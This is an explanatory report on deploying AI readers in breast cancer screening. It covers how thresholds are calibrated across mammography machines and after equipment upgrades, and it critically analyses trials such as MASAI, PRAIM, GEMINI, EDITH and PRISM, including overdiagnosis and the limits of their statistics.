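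A clinic can also base the threshold on the number of women it can handle. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* ran Mirai, a program that estimates the risk of cancer within a year, on 114,229 past local mammograms. The team set the threshold to select the top 10% of scores because they expected to be able to handle that many women. A percentile rule makes the workload predictable, but the share of cancers found can still vary.

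The right threshold also depends on which cases a service sends to arbitration. At the two London centres, Google's system had similar accuracy before arbitration. Warren and colleagues found that using it as the second reader raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, but by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall. A threshold that produces a manageable number of extra arbitrations at the second centre might therefore produce too many at the first.

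The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used Transpara at six sites without recalibrating it for any of them.

### A threshold for each machine

Average results across machines can hide a serious problem with one of them. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from six screening sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, which used machines from three manufacturers. The product scores each examination from 0 to 100. The study first applied one threshold to all machines, then a separate threshold to each.

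| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 | 130 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 | 67 |
| Flagged at shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity at shared threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 | – |
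| Flagged at separate threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity at separate threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |

Philips images scored about 10 points lower on average than the others, even after the team adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. A typical cancer on a Philips image scored 28, barely above the shared threshold. At that threshold the software missed 16 of the 115 cancers that the programme had found at screening, 12 of them on Philips images. A service that checked only the overall sensitivity of 83.8% would not have seen this difference between Philips and other images.

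Separate thresholds reduced the number of flagged women by almost a third. With them, the software detected four more cancers on Philips images and two fewer on Siemens images. It still flagged 12.7% of women, twice the 6.3% whom the human readers sent to a consensus conference.

Blum and colleagues chose their thresholds using the Youden index, a common formula that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. It gives a percentage point of each equal weight. In this study, one percentage point of sensitivity is 1.3 cancers and one of specificity is 225 healthy women, so using the index means accepting up to about 173 extra false alarms to find one more cancer. Each programme has to decide for itself whether it wants a different trade-off.

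The figures for separate thresholds are also less certain than they look. The team had too few cancers to divide the data, so it chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which inflates the results. The sensitivity of 77.1% on Philips images is based on detecting 27 of 35 cancers (95% confidence interval 60% to 90%). None of the 21 cancers on GE images scored between 23 and 29, so we cannot estimate from these data how many cancers a service would miss by raising the GE threshold from 23 to 30. The team also counted interval cancers for only one year.

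Blum and colleagues conclude that the software performed poorly on Philips images even with its own threshold, and that a programme may have to stop using AI on such a machine. The evidence for a lasting weakness is suggestive at best, because the software flagged only 8.4% of women at the Philips threshold, against 12.9% at the Siemens one, and a lower threshold might have found some of the cancers it missed. But their proposed explanation is plausible. According to an executive at the vendor, iCAD, the company trained the software mostly on Siemens, GE and Hologic images.

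Google's system may have a similar gap. Only 0.9% of its training images came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. Warren and colleagues found that on Siemens images, sensitivity after arbitration was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI as the second reader than with two human readers. The difference is two cancers out of 35, which is too few to show a fault but enough to justify testing more Siemens images.

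Where radiologists are shown the score, separate thresholds also make it harder to interpret. In the Swiss programme, nearly a quarter of Siemens images scored 23 or more, but a score of 28 on a Philips image was typical of cancer. A radiologist who reads images from both machines and does not know this could dismiss a Philips score that should cause concern.

### What the past cases have to match

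Schurz and colleagues measured how much a badly chosen set of past cases can worsen a system's results. They used three commercial systems (Lunit INSIGHT, Vara and MammoScreen) and about 46,000 examinations from three Swedish regions. They first set each system's threshold so that it found as many cancers as double reading by radiologists had, then set it again using an unrepresentative sample and recorded how the results changed. The ranges below cover the three systems.

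| Threshold set on | Then used on | Change in cancers found | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| GE images | Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Women aged 40–49 | All women | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Cancers from 2015–2019, healthy women from 2008–2012 | All women | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
| Less dense breasts | All women | +1% to +7% | +4% to +36% |
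| Denser breasts | All women | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |

Setting the threshold with the wrong manufacturer's images did the most harm. Depending on which manufacturer's images were used, the systems either missed up to a third of the cancers they would otherwise have found or raised up to five times as many false alarms. Matching the manufacturer may not be enough, because the systems also performed differently in two regions that both used GE machines. Schurz and colleagues suspect that differences in machine models and software versions explain both this result and the effect of mixing examinations from different years.

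All three systems needed a higher threshold on Philips images than on GE images. But in the Swiss study, the threshold was lower for Philips (16) than for GE (30). A service therefore cannot apply a correction that works for one AI product to another.

The two rows on breast density are hard to reconcile. Women with less dense and denser breasts together make up the whole sample, so if its threshold is too high for one group, it should be too low for the other. Yet thresholds from both groups increased the number of false alarms. Some other feature of the method, perhaps how the team weighted the healthy women, may have raised the figures for every subgroup. The smaller effects in the table are therefore doubtful, but the effect of the manufacturer is too large to explain this way.

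### Running the system silently

Past cases can be out of date, so the next step is a silent run on current ones. Kelly and colleagues did this with Google's system at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. The silent phase covered 9,266 women, including 73 with screen-detected cancers. For these cancers, the AUC per breast was 0.98 in both the silent and retrospective phases.

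The initial thresholds carried over less well. The team had set them on images about eight years older than the new ones, and the AI's recall rates were 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. Before the study, the team had decided that the AI's recall rate should be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and that the AI should lead to less than 2.5 times as many arbitrations as human reading. After about two weeks, they reviewed the recall rates and raised both thresholds.

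The AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second, while the first readers at both services recalled 4.7%. The AI was now just within the 2-point limit at the first service, but it was still 5.3 points above the first reader at the second. There was no third period to test whether another adjustment would have fixed this.

Kelly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shift. The services had brought in a newer Hologic model, and the system had also flagged more women on that model in the retrospective phase. The human readers had become more specific, especially at the second service, and the mix of cases had changed. The results also varied considerably from week to week, which makes drift hard to detect.

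A silent run measures the recall rate quickly because every woman counts towards it. The first service had 1,358 women in the initial period, enough to measure a rate of 11.3% to within about 1.7 percentage points. A group that size would include about 11 women with cancer. If the software found 10 of the 11, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 59% to nearly 100%.

A team that adjusts the threshold after a few weeks therefore has almost no information about missed cancers. The recall rate might be high because the scores have shifted, but it could also be high because more of the women have cancer, in which case raising the threshold would be a mistake. To find out how many cancers the new threshold would miss, the team also has to test it on recent past cases with known outcomes.

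A longer silent run helps, but cancer cases accumulate slowly. A screening service in South Birmingham ran Mia silently for eight months, during which human readers recalled 416 women and diagnosed cancer in 78 of them, according to an abstract in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting (2024)*.

Running the system on live cases also exposes faults unrelated to accuracy. In the Aberdeen evaluation, images from 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, never reached the AI. The cause was an old coding error that ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity, a fault that testing the software on an archive could not have revealed.

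### When the equipment changes

The Aberdeen team knew from the earlier study that an upgrade could disrupt the AI's performance, so they paused all changes to the X-ray machines and their software during the live evaluation. The vendor had advised them to recalibrate before starting, but they lacked the time and the necessary approvals, so they used thresholds from the earlier data. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. With nearly 11,000 women, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise. De Vries and colleagues suggest that ordinary variation in recall rates or a change in the machines' software before the evaluation may explain it. The evaluation also used a newer version of the AI.

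A service can keep its equipment unchanged for a study of a few months, but not for years of routine screening. De Vries and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI with realistic breast phantoms. If staff scanned the same phantom before and after an upgrade, any change in its score would have to come from the equipment, and staff would know about the change before screening the next woman. Nobody has yet shown that phantom scores shift by the same amount as patient scores.

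In Aberdeen, an upgrade shifted the scores, and resetting the threshold largely solved the problem. An upgrade can also change how well a system ranks patients, and resetting the threshold cannot correct that. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied this in elastography, an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a breast lump is by timing waves that pass through it. Waves travel faster through stiff tissue, and cancers tend to be stiffer than benign lumps.

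Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of model on measurements from 1,288 patients, all made with the original software. They tested the models on 385 other patients whose lumps a doctor had measured with both the original software and an updated version. In the first measurement, the average wave speed in the same lumps was 2.95 metres per second with the original software and 4.80 with the updated version. The researchers excluded one model from the comparison because its predicted probabilities did not match the actual results.

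| Model | AUC, original software | AUC, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (combined decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (joined line segments) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Two models improved without retraining, probably because the new software measures very stiff lumps better. The third got worse, but the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The models used a few numbers for each patient instead of whole images, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in mammography. But they do show that an upgrade can help one model and harm another trained on the same data. Cai and colleagues did not test fixed thresholds, but because wave speeds were more than 50% higher after the upgrade, a threshold chosen for the old software could easily have been wrong for all three models.

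### Dismissing low-risk examinations with a guarantee

The threshold matters most when nobody reads the examinations that score below it. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a system to dismiss such examinations and to put a statistical limit on the resulting harm. During training, the program repeatedly calculates which score would currently be a safe threshold for dismissal. It then penalises the model for every image with cancer that scores below that threshold or only slightly above it, which pushes the scores of these images out of the range that would be dismissed.

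After training, the team used a fifth of the cases to choose a final threshold, aiming to keep 98% of cancers above it, and tested the threshold on the rest. They then calculated an upper limit, with 99% confidence, for the cancer rate among the dismissed examinations.

They tested the method on two public collections, one from the 2023 RSNA competition and the other the Canadian screening collection that appears earlier as NLBSD. Shafie and colleagues describe the 149 positive examinations in the Canadian collection as confirmed cancers, not just suspicious findings. When they trained and tested the system on the same collection, it dismissed 19.7% of the Canadian examinations and 14.3% of the RSNA ones, more than with any of the four other training methods they tried.

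In a test of a change of hospital, a model trained on the RSNA images dismissed 12.95% of the Canadian examinations. The upper limit on the cancer rate among those dismissed was 1.06%. These percentages imply that the model dismissed about 621 examinations, one of which showed cancer. A random selection of 621 from this collection would have included about 15 cancers, so the model sorted the examinations usefully.

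However, a limit of 1.06% is not strict for ordinary screening. About 2.5% of the Canadian examinations were positive, but only about 0.9% of women screened in England have cancer, so a group of women picked at random in an English clinic would have a cancer rate below this limit. The share of all cancers that the system dismisses is more informative. It dismissed one of the 119 cancers in the test data, and the same kind of 99% calculation gives an upper limit of about 5% for this share. The system is therefore not guaranteed to meet the target of keeping 98% of cancers.

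Shafie and colleagues also report that their model reached the 98% target on the Canadian images, while a model with standard training did not. This comparison is weak because the data used to set the threshold contained only 30 cancers, so the threshold had to be low enough to catch all 30 to keep 98% of them. A model then missed the target on the test data if the three lowest-scoring cancers in the whole collection were all in that part. With a random split, this happens about half the time for any model. The higher dismissal rates on both collections are better evidence for the method, although the team used only one split for each.

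The guarantee did not carry over to the new hospital. The team could reuse the trained model, but they had to choose a new threshold using Canadian examinations with known outcomes, then calculate a new limit from other Canadian examinations. That limit applies only to future women whose scores follow the same pattern as those in the test data. All the Canadian images came from GE machines built between 2008 and 2010, so even a clinic in the same province could not rely on the limit if it had newer machines. Shafie and colleagues state that the limit does not guarantee future clinical safety.

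The method is still at an early stage. The model's AUC on the Canadian images was 0.72, and the team trained only its final layers, so a stronger system might dismiss many more examinations at the same risk. But a better model would still need follow-up. The Canadian programme counted a woman as free of cancer only after at least two years without an interval cancer. A clinic can correct its recall rate within weeks of a scanner upgrade, but it would need years to renew this kind of guarantee. In the meantime, people would have to resume reading the examinations that the model had been dismissing.

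## Trials and live use in screening programmes

The threshold controls how many women an AI reader flags, but not how radiologists respond to the flags. To measure their response, researchers have to let the software affect the care of real patients and compare the results with ordinary reading. Most American clinics adopted an older generation of software before anyone had shown that it helped, which illustrates why this step matters.

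### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked places on a mammogram that looked like a mass or a cluster of calcifications. The radiologist read the images first, then looked at the marks. Early experiments were promising. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes a general view that CAD could raise cancer detection by up to 20%.

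In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old examinations, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, the radiologists recalled 42.1% of the women with cancer, up from 32.2%, but also 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. Radiologists can get a similar result without software by recalling more women.

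The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and by 2002 Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, was paying for it. Radiologists used it on 74% of American mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

Large studies of everyday practice then found no benefit. Fenton and colleagues (2007) analysed about 429,000 mammograms from 222,000 women at 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted CAD. After adoption, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the cancer detection rate hardly changed (4.15 per 1,000 before and 4.20 after). The AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports the study's sensitivity as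 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and its specificity as 91.6% and 91.4%. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so small differences may reflect who used it, but a large benefit would probably have been visible in the results.

False marks probably explain much of CAD's failure. In the experiment with 19 radiologists, the software made an average of 2.8 marks per examination and marked 82% of the examinations without cancer. At that rate, a radiologist would have to review about 2,800 marks per 1,000 women screened, of whom about eight have cancer. Current systems are far more selective, and one in Germany interrupted radiologists on fewer than 1% of examinations. They won't necessarily fail as CAD did, but its record shows that good laboratory results and wide adoption are not evidence that software helps patients.

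### The MASAI trial

MASAI is the strongest test of a current system so far. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led from Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the examination, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them. The trial tested both uses together, so its results can't separate their effects.

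In an early safety analysis of 80,033 women, the AI group had 44% fewer readings and about 20% more cancers detected, with a confidence interval from no increase to 50%. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 29% increase in cancers detected in the full trial.

Saving work and finding more cancers would not justify single reading if it missed dangerous cancers, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers over the next two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

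| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the researchers could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. That margin is about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate with double reading was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20, but two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed it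 over that limit.

The widely reported figure of "12 per cent fewer" interval cancers also comes from the ratio of 0.88. Lund University announced it under a headline about fewer missed cancers, but the trial does not establish this reduction, because the same confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI had made no difference, each of the 175 interval cancers would have been equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 82 to 93 would occur in more than four out of ten such trials.

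The differences in the more serious cancers are encouraging but uncertain. The largest is the 27% reduction in aggressive types, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only. A trial would need about 1,900 interval cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in them, which at MASAI's rates means well over a million women.

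The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and Gommers and colleagues found it across age groups and breast densities. It applied to invasive cancers but not to in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they started. However, sensitivity can rise for reasons that do not help patients, and MASAI's figures do not rule this out.

MASAI is good evidence that a Swedish programme can use this system to cut reading by almost half without a large increase in missed cancers. Many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening. The trial is weaker evidence for other countries, where radiologists using the system would have different reading habits. Swedish radiologists recalled only 2% of women, less than half the rate in Aberdeen.

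### Other ways of making the comparison

Randomising 100,000 women is slow and expensive, and most other evidence comes from studies with different designs. The table compares MASAI with a second Swedish study (ScreenTrustCAD), a German one (PRAIM), the Aberdeen evaluation (GEMINI) and reports from the Hungarian and Danish programmes. Changes are relative to double reading unless marked otherwise.

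| | How researchers made the comparison | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Random assignment | +29% | About +10% (early analysis) | −44% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Both methods on every woman | +4% | −4% | Not measured live |
| PRAIM | Radiologists chose when to use AI | +17.6% after adjustment | −2.5% after adjustment | Not measured |
| GEMINI, live part | AI checked cases that humans had cleared | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
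| Hungary, routine use | AI checked cases that humans had cleared | +5% | +4% | +4% to +6% across all phases |
| Denmark | Before and after introduction | +1 per 1,000 women | −20.5% | −33.5% |

Cancer detection rose in every study, but recalls rose in some and fell in others, partly because the software was used for different tasks. When the software only checks cases that people have already cleared, as in Aberdeen and Hungary, it cannot lower the number of recalls.

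#### ScreenTrustCAD and paired reading

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the AI all read every examination. The researchers then compared what two radiologists would have found with what one radiologist plus the AI would have found. Because this paired design tests both methods on the same women, differences in age, risk or breast density cannot favour either method. The design can therefore detect small differences between them with fewer women than a randomised trial would need.

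The radiologist and AI together found 4% more cancers, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. The result depended on how readers treated cases that only the AI had flagged.

A paired study cannot answer the question MASAI was designed for. Every woman had the benefit of all three readings, so her chance of an interval cancer was the same whichever pair of readings the researchers were evaluating. They could not observe what would have happened if one of the radiologists had not read the mammograms.

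#### PRAIM and radiologists' choices

The largest completed study has a more serious weakness. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. The 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI, which was made by the Berlin company Vara. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used the AI. Several of the study's authors work at Vara or at the participating clinics.

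The software labelled 56.7% of all examinations "normal" in the list of cases waiting for a reader. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist using the software cleared one of these, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change or keep the decision.

Radiologists could see the "normal" label before they chose which program to read the examination with. Some read the examinations labelled normal with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. As a result, the AI group contained too many easy examinations: 59.4% of its examinations had the label, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The team learned about this during the study and had to replace its original analysis plan.

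The new analysis gave most weight to examinations that, given their pair of readers and the AI's label, could easily have ended up in either group. This changed the results considerably.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

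Adjustment more than doubled the gain in cancers found and turned a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The direction of the first change makes sense because the AI group had more easy cases and so fewer cancers to find. But more easy cases should also have lowered the group's recalls, which were higher before adjustment. The change in recalls must therefore come mostly from adjusting for differences between teams of readers, because teams that recall more women used AI more.

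In one of several checks on their method, Eisemann and colleagues analysed a made-up intervention that could not have had any effect. They correctly estimated almost no effect (0.8%), but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

The same doubt arises because the AI group had 29% fewer cancers of the highest grade, the fastest-growing kind, a difference that was just statistically significant. AI cannot prevent these cancers, so either readers missed more of them in the AI group or the two groups of women still differed. Missing grades may also have contributed, because 66 invasive cancers in the AI group had no recorded grade, compared with 18 in the control group.

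The safety net gives more direct evidence. It alerted radiologists 2,233 times, and they changed their decision 1,077 times. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses (about 0.8 diagnoses per 1,000 women in the AI group). Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second reader of each examination may have flagged some of them independently. The safety net therefore probably added somewhat fewer than 204 diagnoses, though still enough to make a real gain in detection likely.

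#### Live and simulated results in Aberdeen

In GEMINI, the Aberdeen evaluation, 17,421 women attended screening, but the results cover only 10,889. A computer fault kept 29.1% of women's images from reaching the AI. This did little to bias the results, since the affected women had almost the same rates of cancer and recall as the others. The AI's exclusion rules then removed 10.4% of the examinations that reached it, and the women excluded this way may well differ from the rest.

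Routine double reading found 106 cancers. The AI flagged 1,345 examinations that the readers had cleared. Senior readers reviewed these and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. In four of the 11 cases, an arbitrator had already looked at the images and decided against recall.

Eleven extra cancers is a gain of 1.0 per 1,000 women, but with so few cases the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8. Including the women whose images the AI rejected would lower the estimate to 0.9.

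de Vries and colleagues headline a different arrangement, which would find the 11 extra cancers, leave recalls almost unchanged and cut reading by up to 31%. Only the extra cancers come from live use. The savings come from a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need recall. This assumes that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that no colleague would check most of their decisions. The 31% also assumes that one person reviews each case the AI flags. With three reviewers, as Aberdeen sometimes used, the saving falls to 19%.

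The team specified all 17 arrangements before collecting data, so it could not invent a favourable one afterwards. Several met every target the team had set, but with 106 routine cancers, the differences between them are often just one or two cases. The results are better used to decide what to test next than to choose how to run a service.

#### Routine use in Hungary and Denmark

A Hungarian screening provider introduced AI cautiously, in stages that other services could copy. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how the provider added Mia, the product used in Aberdeen, as an extra check after double reading. The provider began with one senior radiologist at one site, extended the trial to four sites, then made the check part of routine care in July 2022. Across the two larger phases, the extra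 check led to 70 more recalls and found 24 more cancers.

The AI check found 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women in the first pilot and 1.4 in the larger pilot, but only 0.7 in routine use. All six women recalled because of the AI in the first pilot had cancer, compared with 11 of 48 in routine use.

Before routine use began, the provider raised the threshold to reduce the workload, so the AI flagged 7.4% of examinations instead of about 11%. This explains little of the decline, since Ng and colleagues calculated that an even stricter threshold would still have found 11 of the 13 extra cancers in the larger pilot. The review process also changed, from three radiologists reviewing every flagged case in that pilot to only one in routine use. The human readers were also finding slightly more cancers by then, which left fewer for the AI. Because the numbers are small, chance could account for much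 of the decline too. Services should still expect a carefully supervised pilot to give better results than ordinary use.

The company that made Mia employed several of the study's authors. The cancer detection rate from double reading was unusually high, at about 14 per 1,000. Ng and colleagues suggest this may be because women were catching up on screening after the pandemic.

In Denmark, the Capital Region around Copenhagen routinely uses AI to help read mammograms. After its introduction, screening detected about one more cancer per 1,000 women than before, with 20.5% fewer recalls and a 33.5% lower reading workload. This is the best combination of results in any of the programmes. The data come from routine practice and unselected examinations, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. New staff, new equipment or a different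 mix of women after the pandemic could all have affected recalls.

### Trials under way in Britain and the United States

Two much larger randomised trials should avoid many of these problems. The British one, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), launched in England on 23 November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Cambridgeshire was the first area to start, according to the Xinhua news agency report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026).

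ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, describes three arms of equal size:

- In the control arm, two people read each examination as usual.
- In the first AI arm, the software replaces the second reader.
- In the second AI arm, the software reads first. One person then reads the low-scoring examinations and two people read the high-scoring ones, and all of them can see the AI's result. Examinations with very high scores always go to arbitration.

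Researchers randomise whole clinic days, so every woman screened at a centre on a given day is in the same arm. This makes it easier for staff to follow the right procedure and prevents radiologists from choosing which cases to read with AI, which they did in Germany. But women screened on the same day may resemble each other, for example because a mobile unit is visiting their town. They then provide less information than the same number of women randomised individually, and the analysis has to allow for this.

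The researchers randomly assign each centre one AI product. An earlier BBC report, *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, put the number of products at five. With about 30 centres, only about six would use each product, so an apparent difference between products could easily be due to differences between their centres. The team therefore also plans to run all the products on the same stored images towards the end of the trial.

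EDITH counts women in their assigned arm even if the AI cannot read their mammograms and two people read them instead. Its results will therefore show the benefit to everyone who attends, whereas GEMINI's cover only women whose mammograms the software accepted.

When a centre joins, it goes through a short set-up period in which two people read every examination and the AI may read it too. Unlike in a silent run, the readers may consider the AI's result when they decide on recall, according to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026). Women are included unless they opt out.

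#### What EDITH counts as success

The researchers will test whether either AI arm detects at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than the control arm, a target they took from MASAI, and whether recalls rise by no more than 2 per 1,000.

The registry entry describes the first test ambiguously. Taken literally, it requires the trial to show that the true gain is at least 1 per 1,000. With 220,000 women in each arm and about 9 cancers found per 1,000, chance could move the measured difference by about 0.6 per 1,000 either way, even before allowing for clinic days, so an AI arm would need a measured gain of about 1.6 per 1,000. The more usual test requires only evidence that the true gain is greater than zero, and a measured gain of about 0.6 per 1,000 would be enough. The researchers probably intend the usual test and chose 1 per 1,000 to calculate how many women they needed, but the choice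 of test could decide whether AI passes.

The two goals also conflict, because finding one more cancer per 1,000 women requires at least one more recall per 1,000, which uses half of the recall margin. If about 4% of women are recalled in the control arm, chance could move the difference in recalls by about 1.2 per 1,000. An AI arm that found exactly one more cancer per 1,000, with no change in false alarms, would then have only about an even chance of passing the recall test. In MASAI's early analysis, recalls rose by about 2 per 1,000, which would use the whole margin.

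The first results will cover only detection and recall. Results on interval cancers will come only after women have had their next screen or more than three years of follow-up. According to the registry entry, the last women will join in November 2028, so the full results cannot be ready before late 2031, and will be later if recruitment takes the three years now planned. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

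#### PRISM

The American trial, PRISM, tests AI as an aid to a single radiologist, which is how CAD was used. In a 2026 UCLA Health article, one of the trial's leaders cites CAD's rapid spread as a warning. The University of California campuses in Los Angeles and Davis lead the trial, with $16 million from a research institute that funds comparisons of treatments, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*.

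BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the registry entry, lists PRISM as recruiting. The trial began in October 2025 with a target of 400,000 participants, and its main data are due to be complete by March 2028. PRISM uses tomosynthesis scans, whereas EDITH's AI products read ordinary mammograms.

In PRISM, an automatic system decides at random, minutes after each scan, whether to attach an AI report. Veeva's *impact of artificial intelligence on breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologist finds out only on opening the examination and can't add a report if there isn't one. This removes the problem that spoiled the original German plan. But the same radiologists read with and without AI, sometimes within minutes. If they learn from the software to notice signs they used to overlook, their unaided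 reading will improve too, and PRISM will underestimate the benefit of AI. If they come to depend on the software, their unaided reading may get worse, which would make the benefit look too large.

### When finding more cancers does not help

The value of a higher cancer detection rate, which all of these studies count as a benefit, depends on what would have happened to the extra cancers if they had not been found at that screen. Some would have caused symptoms within a year or two, and finding them early may save lives. Others would have been found at the next routine screen, when treatment might have worked as well or might have needed to be harsher. The rest would never have caused harm in the woman's lifetime. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to surgery, radiotherapy and worry for no benefit. No test can yet show which group a woman's cancer belongs to, so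 doctors treat nearly all of them.

Overdiagnosis is a particular concern with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not spread outside it. Only some cases become invasive. In PRAIM, the adjusted detection rate for DCIS was 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it, an increase of 68%. The rate for invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. DCIS therefore accounted for more than half of the extra cancers. DCIS is more likely to become invasive if it is high-grade. In Aberdeen, four of the 11 extra cancers were DCIS, three of them high-grade.

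MASAI's published figures allow a rough check on where its extra cancers came from. The sensitivities and interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Counting both kinds, the AI group had about 420 cancers and the control group about 355. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly equal numbers of women with cancer, and a gap of at least 65 would arise by chance only about one time in 50.

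Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would otherwise have been diagnosed after the two years of follow-up, or never. Many were probably found early. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and in Google's retrospective NHS study the software flagged about a quarter of the cancers that screening found three years later. But MASAI's published results can't show how many of the 65 were overdiagnosed.

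By the same calculation, MASAI's higher sensitivity is less reassuring than it looks. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would have been 78.4% (338 out of 431). So about two-thirds of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% would have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers.

Interval cancers are a better measure of benefit because detecting overdiagnosed cancers cannot reduce them. If AI mainly finds cancers early, the women screened with it should have fewer cancers at the next screening round, and the total in the two groups should even out. If the AI group still has more cancers after several rounds of the same screening in both groups, overdiagnosis is the likely reason. Researchers can also check whether fewer women in the AI group have large or advanced cancers at the next round, which would suggest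 that earlier detection was worthwhile.

Deaths from breast cancer would be the most convincing outcome, but even EDITH is too small to measure an effect on them. Screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year among the roughly 2.1 million women screened in the UK, according to Cambridge University figures quoted by 张. If AI increased that benefit by a tenth, it would prevent about one more death for every 16,000 women screened, or 14 in an EDITH arm of 220,000. If about 200 women in each arm eventually died of breast cancer, chance alone would often produce a difference of 20. Those deaths would also take ten years or more to occur, and by then the services would have replaced the software and the X-ray machines.

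## What the human reader can and cannot catch

In nearly all the trials described so far, a person made the final decision on recall. Human review can make an imperfect AI system safe only if the reader notices the cancers that the software misses and accepts its findings when they are right.

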